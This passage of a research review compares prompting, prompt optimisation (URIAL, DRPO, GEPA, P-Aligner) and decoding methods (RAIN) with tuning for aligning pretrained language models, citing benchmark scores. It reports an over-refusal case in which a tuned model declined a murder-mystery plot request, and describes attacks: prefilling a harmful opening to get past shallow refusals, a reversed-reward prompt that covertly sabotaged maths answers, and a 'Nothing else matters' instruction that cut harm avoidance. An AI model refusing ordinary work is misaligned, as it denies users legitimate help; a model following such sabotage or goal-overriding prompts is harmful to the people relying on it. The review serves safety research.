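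Lin and colleagues wrote the examples by hand, but they "restyled" plain answers to imitate ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the prompt copies a style that tuning had produced in other models. The first example answers a question about types of renewable energy with a greeting, a numbered list with details, and a friendly closing paragraph. The second explains how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. In the third, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money. The assistant sympathises, declines, suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft, and warns about the consequences of violence.

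To test it, they assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 requests from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 requests, which were all harmful or provocative, for safety on the same scale. The table gives the safety scores.

| Pretrained model | Bare template | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Official tuned version |
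|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 (RLHF) |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 (instruction tuning) |

For Llama-2-7B, three ordinary examples without the system prompt or the restyling scored only 1.97, and three examples retrieved to match each question scored 2.17. The prompt's content therefore mattered a great deal, and the written rules may account for much of the effect. With Llama-2-70B, Lin and colleagues also tried a version that kept the system prompt and only the example about renewable energy. It scored 4.88 for safety, although it included no example of a refusal.

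Going from three examples to eight raised Llama-2-7B's average safety score from 4.29 to 4.97. An average can make the remaining failures look small. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, then 4.29 would mean about 36 highly unsafe answers out of 200, and 4.97 would mean one or two. But the extra examples doubled the length of the prompt and lowered the scores for the other five qualities, including helpfulness, which fell from 4.22 to 4.08.

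On overall quality, URIAL with three examples scored higher than the tuned versions of Mistral-7B (4.63 against 4.44) and Llama-2-70B (4.74 against 4.67), but lower than the tuned version of Llama-2-7B (4.33 against 4.47). For each of the two models where URIAL scored higher, human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers. They called more than 70% of the pairs a tie, and in the rest they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

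The safety result is impressive for a page and a half of text, but it is based on only 200 single requests and the scores of one judge model. Annotators approved 94.1% of the explanations they checked, but GPT-4 wrote those, and a different model scored the safety answers. A model that refuses every harmful request for the wrong reason, such as one that refuses nearly everything, would also get full marks under the rubric. Lin and colleagues give an example of over-refusal in which Llama-2-70B-Chat, asked for a twist for a murder mystery, declined to promote "harmful or illegal activities", while the prompted model offered ten ideas. One case can't show how common the problem was. The 200 requests also didn't test whether the prompt would keep working over a long conversation.

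### A wider test on MT-Bench

URIAL's lead over tuned models did not extend to most newer models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the pretrained version of GPT-4, which outsiders can rarely test.

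| Model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

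The prompted models fell behind the tuned models mostly on the follow-up questions. For GPT-4, the gap was one point on the first turn and four on the second. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why the models did poorly on a second question. In some tests, the models did worse on the second question with URIAL than with no prompt.

The sampling settings also mattered. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to zero and had penalised repetition. With similar settings, the pretrained Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. So for ordinary questions, much of the prompt's apparent effect came from the sampling settings. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and a pretrained model easily goes wrong after one. The tuned model scored about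 the same at every setting. Sampling doesn't explain the safety gains on just-eval-instruct, because Lin and colleagues also used zero temperature and a repetition penalty with the bare template.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt. Its written rules had almost no effect on MT-Bench scores, while each extra example raised the first-turn score and lowered the second. This need not contradict the safety score of 4.88 that Llama-2-70B reached with the rules and one harmless example, because the prompt that Zhao and colleagues print has no rule against harmful content and no example of a refusal. Its rules ask for comprehensive, well-structured answers, which the examples already demonstrate, so their result shows little about rules for safety.

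Their experiments with mismatched examples support the idea that prompts mainly convey a style. Llama-3.1-8B had a first-turn score of 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three. It still scored 6.83 when the examples contained only the answers. Pairing each question with an answer to a different type of question lowered the score to 3.73, well below the score without examples. Wrong labels had done little harm in an earlier study of classification tasks by Min and colleagues, so open-ended answers evidently depend more on good examples.

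### More examples, and tuning on the same ones

Llama-3.1-8B has a context window of 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 200 examples. Zhao and colleagues filled it with answers from SkillMix, a high-quality collection that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. First-turn scores rose over the first 10 to 30 examples, levelled off, and dipped slightly beyond 100.

Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL, kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the process for a fifth and sixth. The fourth raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61 on the first turn, and all three together raised it to 7.81, against 8.27 for the tuned model. Selecting on the test itself flatters these numbers, although the new prompts also did somewhat better on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Examples that suited one pretrained model did not reliably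 help another. (Singla and colleagues' method also searches for a better prompt, but has a model write the revisions.)

Two-turn examples made up part of the loss on follow-up questions. Extending each of URIAL's three examples by one exchange raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping URIAL's original examples and adding three two-turn examples based on SkillMix, with a label to separate the two groups, raised it to 6.71. The tuned model scored 7.73. Multi-turn examples had already helped in tuning. In ten test conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when trained only on single answers, and on 1 of 46 when its training data also included 30 dialogues.

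Official tuned models have learned from far more data than any prompt can hold, so comparing them with prompts doesn't show whether a difference comes from the method or the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave a pretrained model the same SkillMix examples either in its prompt or as training data. On the first turn, Mistral-7B v0.2 did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when given 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to catch up. These results suggest that prompting can work better than tuning when only a few good examples are available.

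Tuning scored higher than prompting on the second turn throughout. Adding training examples raised the second-turn score, while adding examples to the prompt lowered it. The effect of tuning carried over to the second turn even though every training example had only one. This is the study's most useful result for anyone interested in lasting behaviour, although it only covers two-turn conversations about ordinary tasks.

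### Why the two studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lin and colleagues found that URIAL beat tuning on just-eval-instruct with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B. With the same models, URIAL also beat tuning on the first turn of MT-Bench but lost on the second. Just-eval-instruct doesn't measure second-turn performance because it scores one answer at a time.

The newer models account for much of the rest. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted version's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. Meta's tuning had improved a great deal, but the prompt was still one designed around older models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may also differ between models because of differences in pretraining.

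MT-Bench also gives more weight to hard tasks. Its eight equal categories include coding, mathematics and reasoning. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on mathematics, against 7.85 and 7.35 for the tuned model. Lin and colleagues had warned that such tasks might still need tuning. Their benchmark drew only 8% of its requests from MT-Bench, and it scored engagement separately, which favours a prompt with many friendly greetings.

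These results don't show which method is safer. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, so a model could score much worse on coding and still refuse every harmful request. Zhao and colleagues leave safety to other work.

### Newer pretrained models

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated the just-eval-instruct comparison on newer models, with GPT-4 as the judge throughout. These are the models' English safety scores.

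| Model | Bare template | URIAL, 3 examples | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

For the two larger models, the small differences between URIAL and tuning were not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B still scored lower than its tuned version on helpfulness (3.99 against 4.80), so a prompt can come much closer to tuning on refusals than on useful answers. This fits the token analysis, in which a refusal depends on its first few words.

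The smallest models gained less from the prompt. Llama 3.2 1B with URIAL also produced unusable output, such as endless repetition or unrequested computer code, on 13.4% of requests. Tuning did not guarantee safety either, since the tuned EuroLLM 1.7B scored below its pretrained version. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect this is because EuroLLM's developers had not trained it on human preferences.

The prompt was less reliable in other languages. In Spanish, Llama's safety score was 3.69 with URIAL's three examples, compared with 4.93 for the tuned model. Using 12 examples raised the score to 4.85, but GPT-4 had written the additional examples, so the gain came partly from model-generated text. With 24 examples, the general quality of the answers fell.

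*RIDE* (2025) also found that the pretrained Mistral-7B v0.1, when prompted with examples restyled on different principles, beat its official tuned version on three datasets. URIAL had already done well with the same pair of models, and the tuned model is a fairly weak baseline.

The latest pretrained models in these comparisons are Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used them to turn the hypothesis into something measurable. Its original wording leaves "knowledge" and "format" undefined, and critics, Lambert among them, had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well past a thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask instead how much information somebody has to add to a model to reach a given score:

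$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here T is a task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and P a program that may use those weights. The program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or a small set of new weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program can reach the target score on many hard tasks when it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the experiments give upper limits on it.

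A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without a program, none of the pretrained models had exceeded 29.6%. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, which generally brought only modest gains. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached its best scores with programs of about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instruction following, far more than a prompt can hold. After post-training (all tuning after pretraining), making the program larger than about one kilobyte made hardly any difference.

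So pretraining made strong performance possible, and post-training made it achievable with a short prompt. Part of the improvement from post-training may reflect practice, because both developers had included data for these two tasks in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following. Safety might need less added information than these tasks if it takes only a polite refusal, or more if it takes fine judgement about which requests to refuse.

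### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether pretrained models give fewer harmful answers when the opening words of a refusal are written for them. They used 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Llama-2-7B gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time without this opening and 2.1% of the time when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

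Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning uses this shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the same requests. To see what tuning had changed beyond the opening, they took harmful answers from another model and measured the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained models at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

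Lin and colleagues found that a pretrained model agrees with a tuned one when given the start of a good answer. Qi and colleagues found that a tuned model behaves much like a pretrained one when given the start of a harmful answer, which the rank test could not show. With such a start, the tuned models' rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to more than half.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to recover from a harmful opening. People who write sample answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to be penalised for. This reliance on the first few tokens also helps explain why further fine-tuning can undo safety so quickly, since such training changes those tokens most.

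The finding explains how prompting can raise a pretrained model's score on a safety test from 1.57 to 4.97 without changing its weights. The prompt only has to make the model likely to open with a refusal, and the model can complete the response using what it learned in pretraining. For the same reason, matching a tuned model on single requests is a modest achievement. Both methods may depend on the first few words of the response, so anything that gets the model past those words without a refusal could defeat either one.

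Training can also affect later parts of an answer if developers design it to. Qi and colleagues further tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary questions to keep the model useful. When an answer began with up to 40 harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully less than 5% of the time, compared with up to 57% before. Its win rate on a test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference training in stages. Averaged over three models, a measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens.

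Even where tuning has changed a model's output only shallowly, its activations may still indicate that an answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined tuned models' activations partway through harmful answers. The signs of harm grew clearer as the answer went on, but they appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. They were much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

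URIAL's effect appears to be even shallower than tuning's. Zhao and colleagues measured how far it shifted Mistral-7B v0.2 from its unprompted distribution at each token of 25 SkillMix answers. The shift was large for the first few tokens and then dropped to almost nothing. Tuning on only three examples produced a shift that lasted through the later tokens, and tuning on 4,000 produced a larger one. Those answers were ordinary and harmless, so a prompt with explicit safety rules might keep more of its influence when an answer starts to become harmful.

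## Prompts that a model writes in advance

People wrote URIAL by hand, and Zhao and colleagues found that examples chosen for one pretrained model did not reliably help another. A developer could instead have a model write, test and revise a prompt before any user arrives. Singla and colleagues built a method for this called Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization (DRPO). It produces a system prompt and a few in-context examples, the same two parts as URIAL.

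### How DRPO searches

DRPO uses an evaluator, which scores answers, and an optimiser, which rewrites text in response to the scores. GPT-4 Turbo did both jobs.

The method prepares the examples first, starting with 16 questions and their answers. Half of the questions are harmful requests and half are ordinary ones. The evaluator criticises an answer and the optimiser rewrites it, five times in a row. Only one version exists at a time, so the method doesn't choose among alternatives. Every steered model then receives the same finished examples.

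The system prompt comes second, and each model gets its own. The search starts from "You are a helpful assistant." and runs for 20 rounds, each with a new question:

1. The evaluator picks between two and five criteria that suit the question. It has a list of 14, such as clarity, safety and empathy, and may add its own.
2. The steered model answers the question, using the current system prompt and the two finished examples most similar to the question.
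3. The evaluator scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gives reasons.
4. The optimiser reads the prompt, the answer, the scores and the earlier prompts, and writes a new system prompt.

This is a beam search, which means that it carries several candidates forward instead of one. DRPO keeps the two best prompts after each round and tries three rewrites of each, or about 120 rewrites in all. If $K_x$ is the set of criteria chosen for question x, and $s_k(y)$ is the score of answer y on criterion k, the reward is the plain average

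$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{|K_x|} \sum_{k \in K_x} s_k(y).$$

In an example from Singla and colleagues, a model lists average December temperatures for US states. The answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for factual accuracy, but only 2 for admitting the model's limitations. The next system prompt states that the model has no access to the internet or real-time data.

Averaging affects safety. Suppose a user asks how to break into a noisy neighbour's wireless speaker and switch it off, and the evaluator picks three criteria. The scores below are invented, and all four prompts are tested on this question.

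| System prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Empathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Adds: decline to help with break-ins and suggest lawful alternatives | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Adds: acknowledge the user's frustration and give full details | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Adds: refuse anything that involves other people's property | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |

The search keeps the second and third prompts. It rightly drops the fourth, which would cause over-refusal, but it also keeps a prompt that helps with the break-in, because that prompt's warmth and detail made up for the harm. If the next question is about cooking, the evaluator may not pick safety as a criterion, and the harmful prompt could rank first. About 23% of the 180 questions in the pool come from a collection of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. If questions are drawn at random,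 20 rounds would include about five of them.

### Scores on just-eval-instruct

Singla and colleagues tested the prompts on the 800 ordinary requests in just-eval-instruct. GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses, and the table gives the average score over the five qualities other than safety.

| Model | Pretrained, basic prompt | Pretrained, URIAL | Pretrained, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
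|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | unclear | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

(The published URIAL scores for pretrained Llama 3 8B match those for tuned Mistral 7B in every column, probably because of a copying error.)

With DRPO prompts, pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored higher than their tuned versions did with a basic prompt. Pretrained Llama 3 8B scored lower than its tuned version, which fits the MT-Bench results, where prompted pretrained models fell further behind tuned ones as Meta's tuning improved. Giving tuned models only a basic prompt also understates what they can do, because developers can give them good prompts too. When both versions had DRPO prompts, the two Mistral 7B versions scored the same, and the tuned version scored higher for both Llamas, by about half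 a point for Llama 3 8B.

About two thirds of pretrained Mistral 7B's lead over its tuned version came from depth and engagement. The pretrained model's optimised prompt includes instructions to use vivid language, storytelling and relatable examples. The evaluator's criteria included all five qualities that the benchmark measures, and the evaluator and the judge were two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The search therefore optimised for much the same scores that the benchmark reported, with nearly the same model doing the scoring. However, the benchmark's questions were new, because the pool excluded them.

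### Which part of the prompt matters

Most of the gain came from the examples. With the two examples included, replacing the optimised system prompt with a basic one lowered the score of pretrained Mistral 7B by only 0.02 points and that of Llama 2 70B by only 0.06. Removing the examples but keeping the optimised system prompt lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 4.23 to 3.63. Without examples, the optimised prompt did help, since the same model scored only 2.02 with a basic one.

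The search through about 120 system prompts was the most elaborate part of DRPO but contributed least, while the examples came from five simple revisions each. Fitting the criteria to the question seems to have mattered more. Tuned Mistral 7B scored 4.06 with criteria chosen for each question and 3.86 with a fixed list of six at both stages. Using question-specific criteria only for the examples raised the score to 4.02. Beam search beat a simpler search that keeps one prompt at a time by 0.04, a difference too small to rely on.

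The way DRPO picks examples could also affect safety. An openly harmful request will probably retrieve examples of refusals, because those are the most similar to it. A disguised request may resemble an ordinary question and retrieve ordinary examples, although this is where examples of refusals would help most. Singla and colleagues do not report testing this.

### How much of this is "self"-alignment?

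Very little of DRPO's prompting is self-generated in the strict sense, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts for the models being steered. People wrote the 14 criteria for judging answers and the optimiser's instructions, which call for a "helpful, ethical assistant" and tell the optimiser to mention "avoiding answering malicious questions". The search therefore didn't discover the warning against illegal and harmful requests in Mistral 7B's final prompt. People still decide what counts as a good answer, although DRPO doesn't need them to rate answers.

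Other work comes closer to having a model write its own prompt without outside help. The tuned models that Wang and colleagues studied refined their safety guidelines from their own errors and chose the best version themselves. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a pretrained model label data without human answers, searching for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on such labels produced an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. This suggests that a pretrained model can supply much of the judgement that DRPO got from GPT-4 Turbo. But the method then changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show that the model could write itself a good prompt.

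### The missing safety scores

Singla and colleagues left out the results for the benchmark's harmful requests. They say tuned models, URIAL and DRPO all scored consistently high on these, and take this as a sign that methods like theirs can produce "very safe models".

High scores for every method suggest that they all handle easy cases well, but they don't show that the methods are equally safe, because a test that nearly every method passes can't distinguish between them. Suppose one prompt fails on 1 harmful request in 100 and another on 1 in 1,000, and that a failure scores 1 and a safe answer 5. Their expected averages are 4.96 and 4.996, so a tenfold difference in failures changes the average score by less than 0.04. On 200 harmful requests, the first prompt would fail about twice, with a 13% chance of not failing at all. Over a million, it would fail about 10,000 times and the second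 prompt about 1,000 times.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that the same requests do distinguish between weaker models. DRPO would need harder tests, such as disguised requests or long conversations, to compare the stronger ones. Publishing the scores would also have let readers check how close the models came to the maximum.

### Rewriting the user's request

In *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a small model improves each user's question by rewriting it, and the main model answers the new version. DRPO instead improves the text in front of the question.

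Song and colleagues trained the rewriter on the results of a search run in advance. GPT-4 rewrote each of 10,000 requests according to one of ten principles at a time, such as adding background or asking for a polite refusal if the content is offensive. Llama 3.1 8B wrote three answers to every new version. A reward model then scored the answers against the original request, so that changing the subject could not raise a rewrite's score. The researchers used the average score to choose which branches of a search tree to explore further. They then used the best and worst rewrites from each tree as preference data to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which rewrites a request in a single pass. This takes 108 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for running the search with GPT-4 when the request arrives.

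A judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's on four sets of ordinary requests. P-Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's average win rate from about 7% to 58%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, apparently the pretrained version, from about 1% to 23%. Llama won 14% of the time with URIAL alone and 24% with both methods, so their gains overlap a good deal.

The answering model's weights stay fixed, but a second model writes the text that steers it, and that model had been tuned and then trained again on GPT-4's rewrites. Two of the ten principles concern harm, and 1,500 of the starting requests come from a harmlessness collection, but Song and colleagues report no safety benchmark. They need one because several of the other principles make a request clearer and more detailed, which could make the answer to a dangerous request more useful and so more dangerous.

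### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

DRPO and P-Aligner both rely on a model to score answers. For many tasks, a program can check the results, which allows a cleaner comparison between writing prompts and changing weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt writing with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely.

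GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, runs it on three training tasks, and gives a model the full record, including the reasoning and any written feedback, such as a list of documents that the attempt failed to find. The model then proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation task, even if their average score is mediocre. This keeps prompts that do well on only some tasks, which a search for the best average would discard. This approach averaged 61.3 across four tasks, compared with 54.0 for beam search, which DRPO uses.

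These are the scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Precise output rules (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
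| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's lead comes from the first two tasks, where the model writes search queries. A learned prompt for HotpotQA states that the first search has usually found one of the relevant documents and that the second should look for what is missing, not paraphrase the question. A prompt can give this advice in a few sentences, while a model trained with GRPO has to learn it by trial and error. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, perhaps because solving hard problems depends more on practice than on advice. In most of these runs GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but the gap was similar when it trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

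GEPA writes instructions but no examples, and on GPT-4.1 Mini it beat an optimiser that searches for both (65.2 against 58.7). In DRPO, by contrast, most of the gain came from the examples. The results probably differ because GEPA's models were already tuned to follow instructions, whereas a pretrained model first has to be shown what an answer looks like. DRPO's results support this explanation, since removing the examples lowered the score of pretrained Llama 2 70B by 0.60 points but that of the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 0.21. GEPA's results therefore show only what a prompt can add to a tuned model.

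### Moving a prompt to another model

Developers replace their models often, and a prompt that works only on the old model has to be rewritten. With DRPO's examples in place, pretrained Mistral 7B scored 4.06 with its own system prompt, 4.03 with Llama 2 70B's and 4.04 with a basic one. Llama 2 70B scored 4.23 with its own prompt, 4.19 with Mistral's and 4.17 with the basic one. Swapping the prompts barely changed the scores, but each model's own prompt also scored only slightly higher than the basic one.

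When a prompt is used on another model, more of the gain can carry over if the original gain is large. Prompts that Qwen3 8B wrote for itself with GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points that GPT-4.1 Mini gained from its own prompts. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which tested diversity in creative writing, Qwen3-1.7B kept about two thirds of the diversity gain when it used prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

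Other results on moving prompts between models are less encouraging. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They usually helped, but less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the search's starting prompt. Some prompts that *APO-DD* (2026) optimised for Qwen3.5-9B also did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the prompts they started from. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found improvements in 31 of 49 pairings and losses in 16. The widest test of system prompts, in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), tried every pairing of 11 models on logical inference questions. Prompts taken from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

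Examples may transfer better between models if they are long enough. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut examples to the minimum that one model needed, then tested them on five others. Two sets, of about 90 and 153 tokens, worked at least 90% of the time on average, but one set from Qwen 2.5 32B failed on every other model.

None of these experiments measured refusals, but they give developers good reason to repeat the safety tests whenever they use the same prompt with a different model.

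### What task accuracy leaves out

GEPA is strong evidence that a model can write text that changes behaviour as much as reinforcement learning does, with far fewer rollouts, on tasks where success can be measured. Its privacy task is the closest to safety. In that task, a trusted model must remove personal details from a user's request before passing it to an outside model. But the score combines privacy with the quality of the final answer, so the 91.9 result doesn't show how many details leaked.

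The search can also produce harmful prompts if the reward favours them. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the original instructions and added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most of the answers then ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Few people reading that prompt would have guessed its effect, so checking model-written prompts by eye, as Singla and colleagues did, may miss harmful ones.

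A prompt search that scores only task success could make a model less safe without anyone intending it. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh operational goals against harm to people, added an instruction telling models to achieve the goal because "Nothing else matters". Harm avoidance dropped sharply in several models, by 55 points in a version of Gemini and by somewhat less in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A person wrote that instruction, but an optimiser rewarded only for reaching goals could well keep a similar one.

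The obvious remedy is to include harm in the score. *SafeTune* (2026) searches over system prompts and generation settings for answers that are less harmful but still relevant. Settings that encouraged repetition helped with both. Such a search still minimises average harm over a fixed set of requests, whereas an attacker looks for a single request on which the prompt fails.

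## Models that judge and revise their own answers as they write

A prompt written in advance has to work on requests its author never saw. Checking each answer as the model produces it could catch failures the author did not foresee. RAIN has the model check its output every few tokens, Reflect after a complete answer, and ALIGN3 during the reasoning before the answer. All three leave the weights fixed and need the model to recognise a bad answer it was about to give.

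### RAIN: searching and rewinding

In ordinary generation, the program can't take a token back. This matters for safety because, as Qi and colleagues found, tuned models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, let the program go back. Their method, Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, works with short runs of tokens called token sets:

1. The model proposes several token sets that could come next, and the program records the probability of each.
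2. The program picks one using the rule below, and keeps picking until it reaches the end of the text explored so far.
3. The same model answers a multiple-choice question about whether this text is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. Models may favour option A or option B whatever it contains, so the program asks twice with the options swapped and averages the scores.
4. The program updates the average score of every token set on the path, adds new continuations at the end, and rewinds to where it started.
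5. After enough searches, the most-visited token set becomes a permanent part of the answer, and the process starts again from there.

The rule picks the token set with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where v is the set's average score so far, p is its probability under the model, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the candidates at that point. The first term favours text that has looked harmless. The second favours likely text that the search has barely explored, and c sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues used c = 2.

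Suppose that one candidate agrees to a harmful request. It has a probability of 0.7 and an average score of −0.5 after three visits. Another candidate declines, with a probability of 0.3 and an average of 0.6 after one visit. N is 4, so the two values are

$$-0.5 + 2 \times 0.7 \times \frac{2}{4} = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 + 2 \times 0.3 \times \frac{2}{2} = 1.2.$$

The search follows the second candidate, although the model alone would pick the first more than twice as often. If the text it finds there scores −1, the second candidate's average drops to −0.2 and its value to 0.25. The first candidate's value is now higher, at 0.28, so the search goes back to it.

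RAIN is therefore a form of reward-guided decoding in which the model is prompted to score its own candidates. It also uses a small outside network, Sentence-BERT, to apply part of each score to similar candidates. When Li and colleagues removed that step in a test on LLaMA-2-chat 13B, the success rate of adversarial prompts rose only from 19% to 22%.

### How well RAIN works

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers from three pretrained models and how accurately each model judged harm.

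| Model | Ordinary sampling | Model's own pick from 500 answers | RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 52 |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 81 |

RAIN made LLaMA 30B much safer without making it less helpful. On the three largest models, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation. Picking from 500 finished answers took 500 times as long and worked less well, probably because the model judges the answers only after writing them. RAIN also did about as well as versions of LLaMA 30B that Li and colleagues had tuned with RLHF or AI feedback.

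The smallest models judged harm barely better than chance, but RAIN still made their answers about five points safer, possibly because it averages many verdicts. The majority of 25 independent verdicts is right about 85% of the time if each verdict is right 60% of the time, but only 58% of the time if each is right 52% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

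Accuracy also doesn't show which way a judge errs. If 80% of the answers in a test were harmless, a judge that approved everything would be 80% accurate but would miss every harmful one.

Ten people also rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B. They rated 89.5% harmless with ordinary sampling and 96.6% with RAIN, compared with GPT-4's ratings of 91.1% and 98.3%. The human ratings confirmed the improvement, but people still found twice as many harmful answers after RAIN as GPT-4 did.

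The method can also help tuned models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers from 69.2% to 74.1%.

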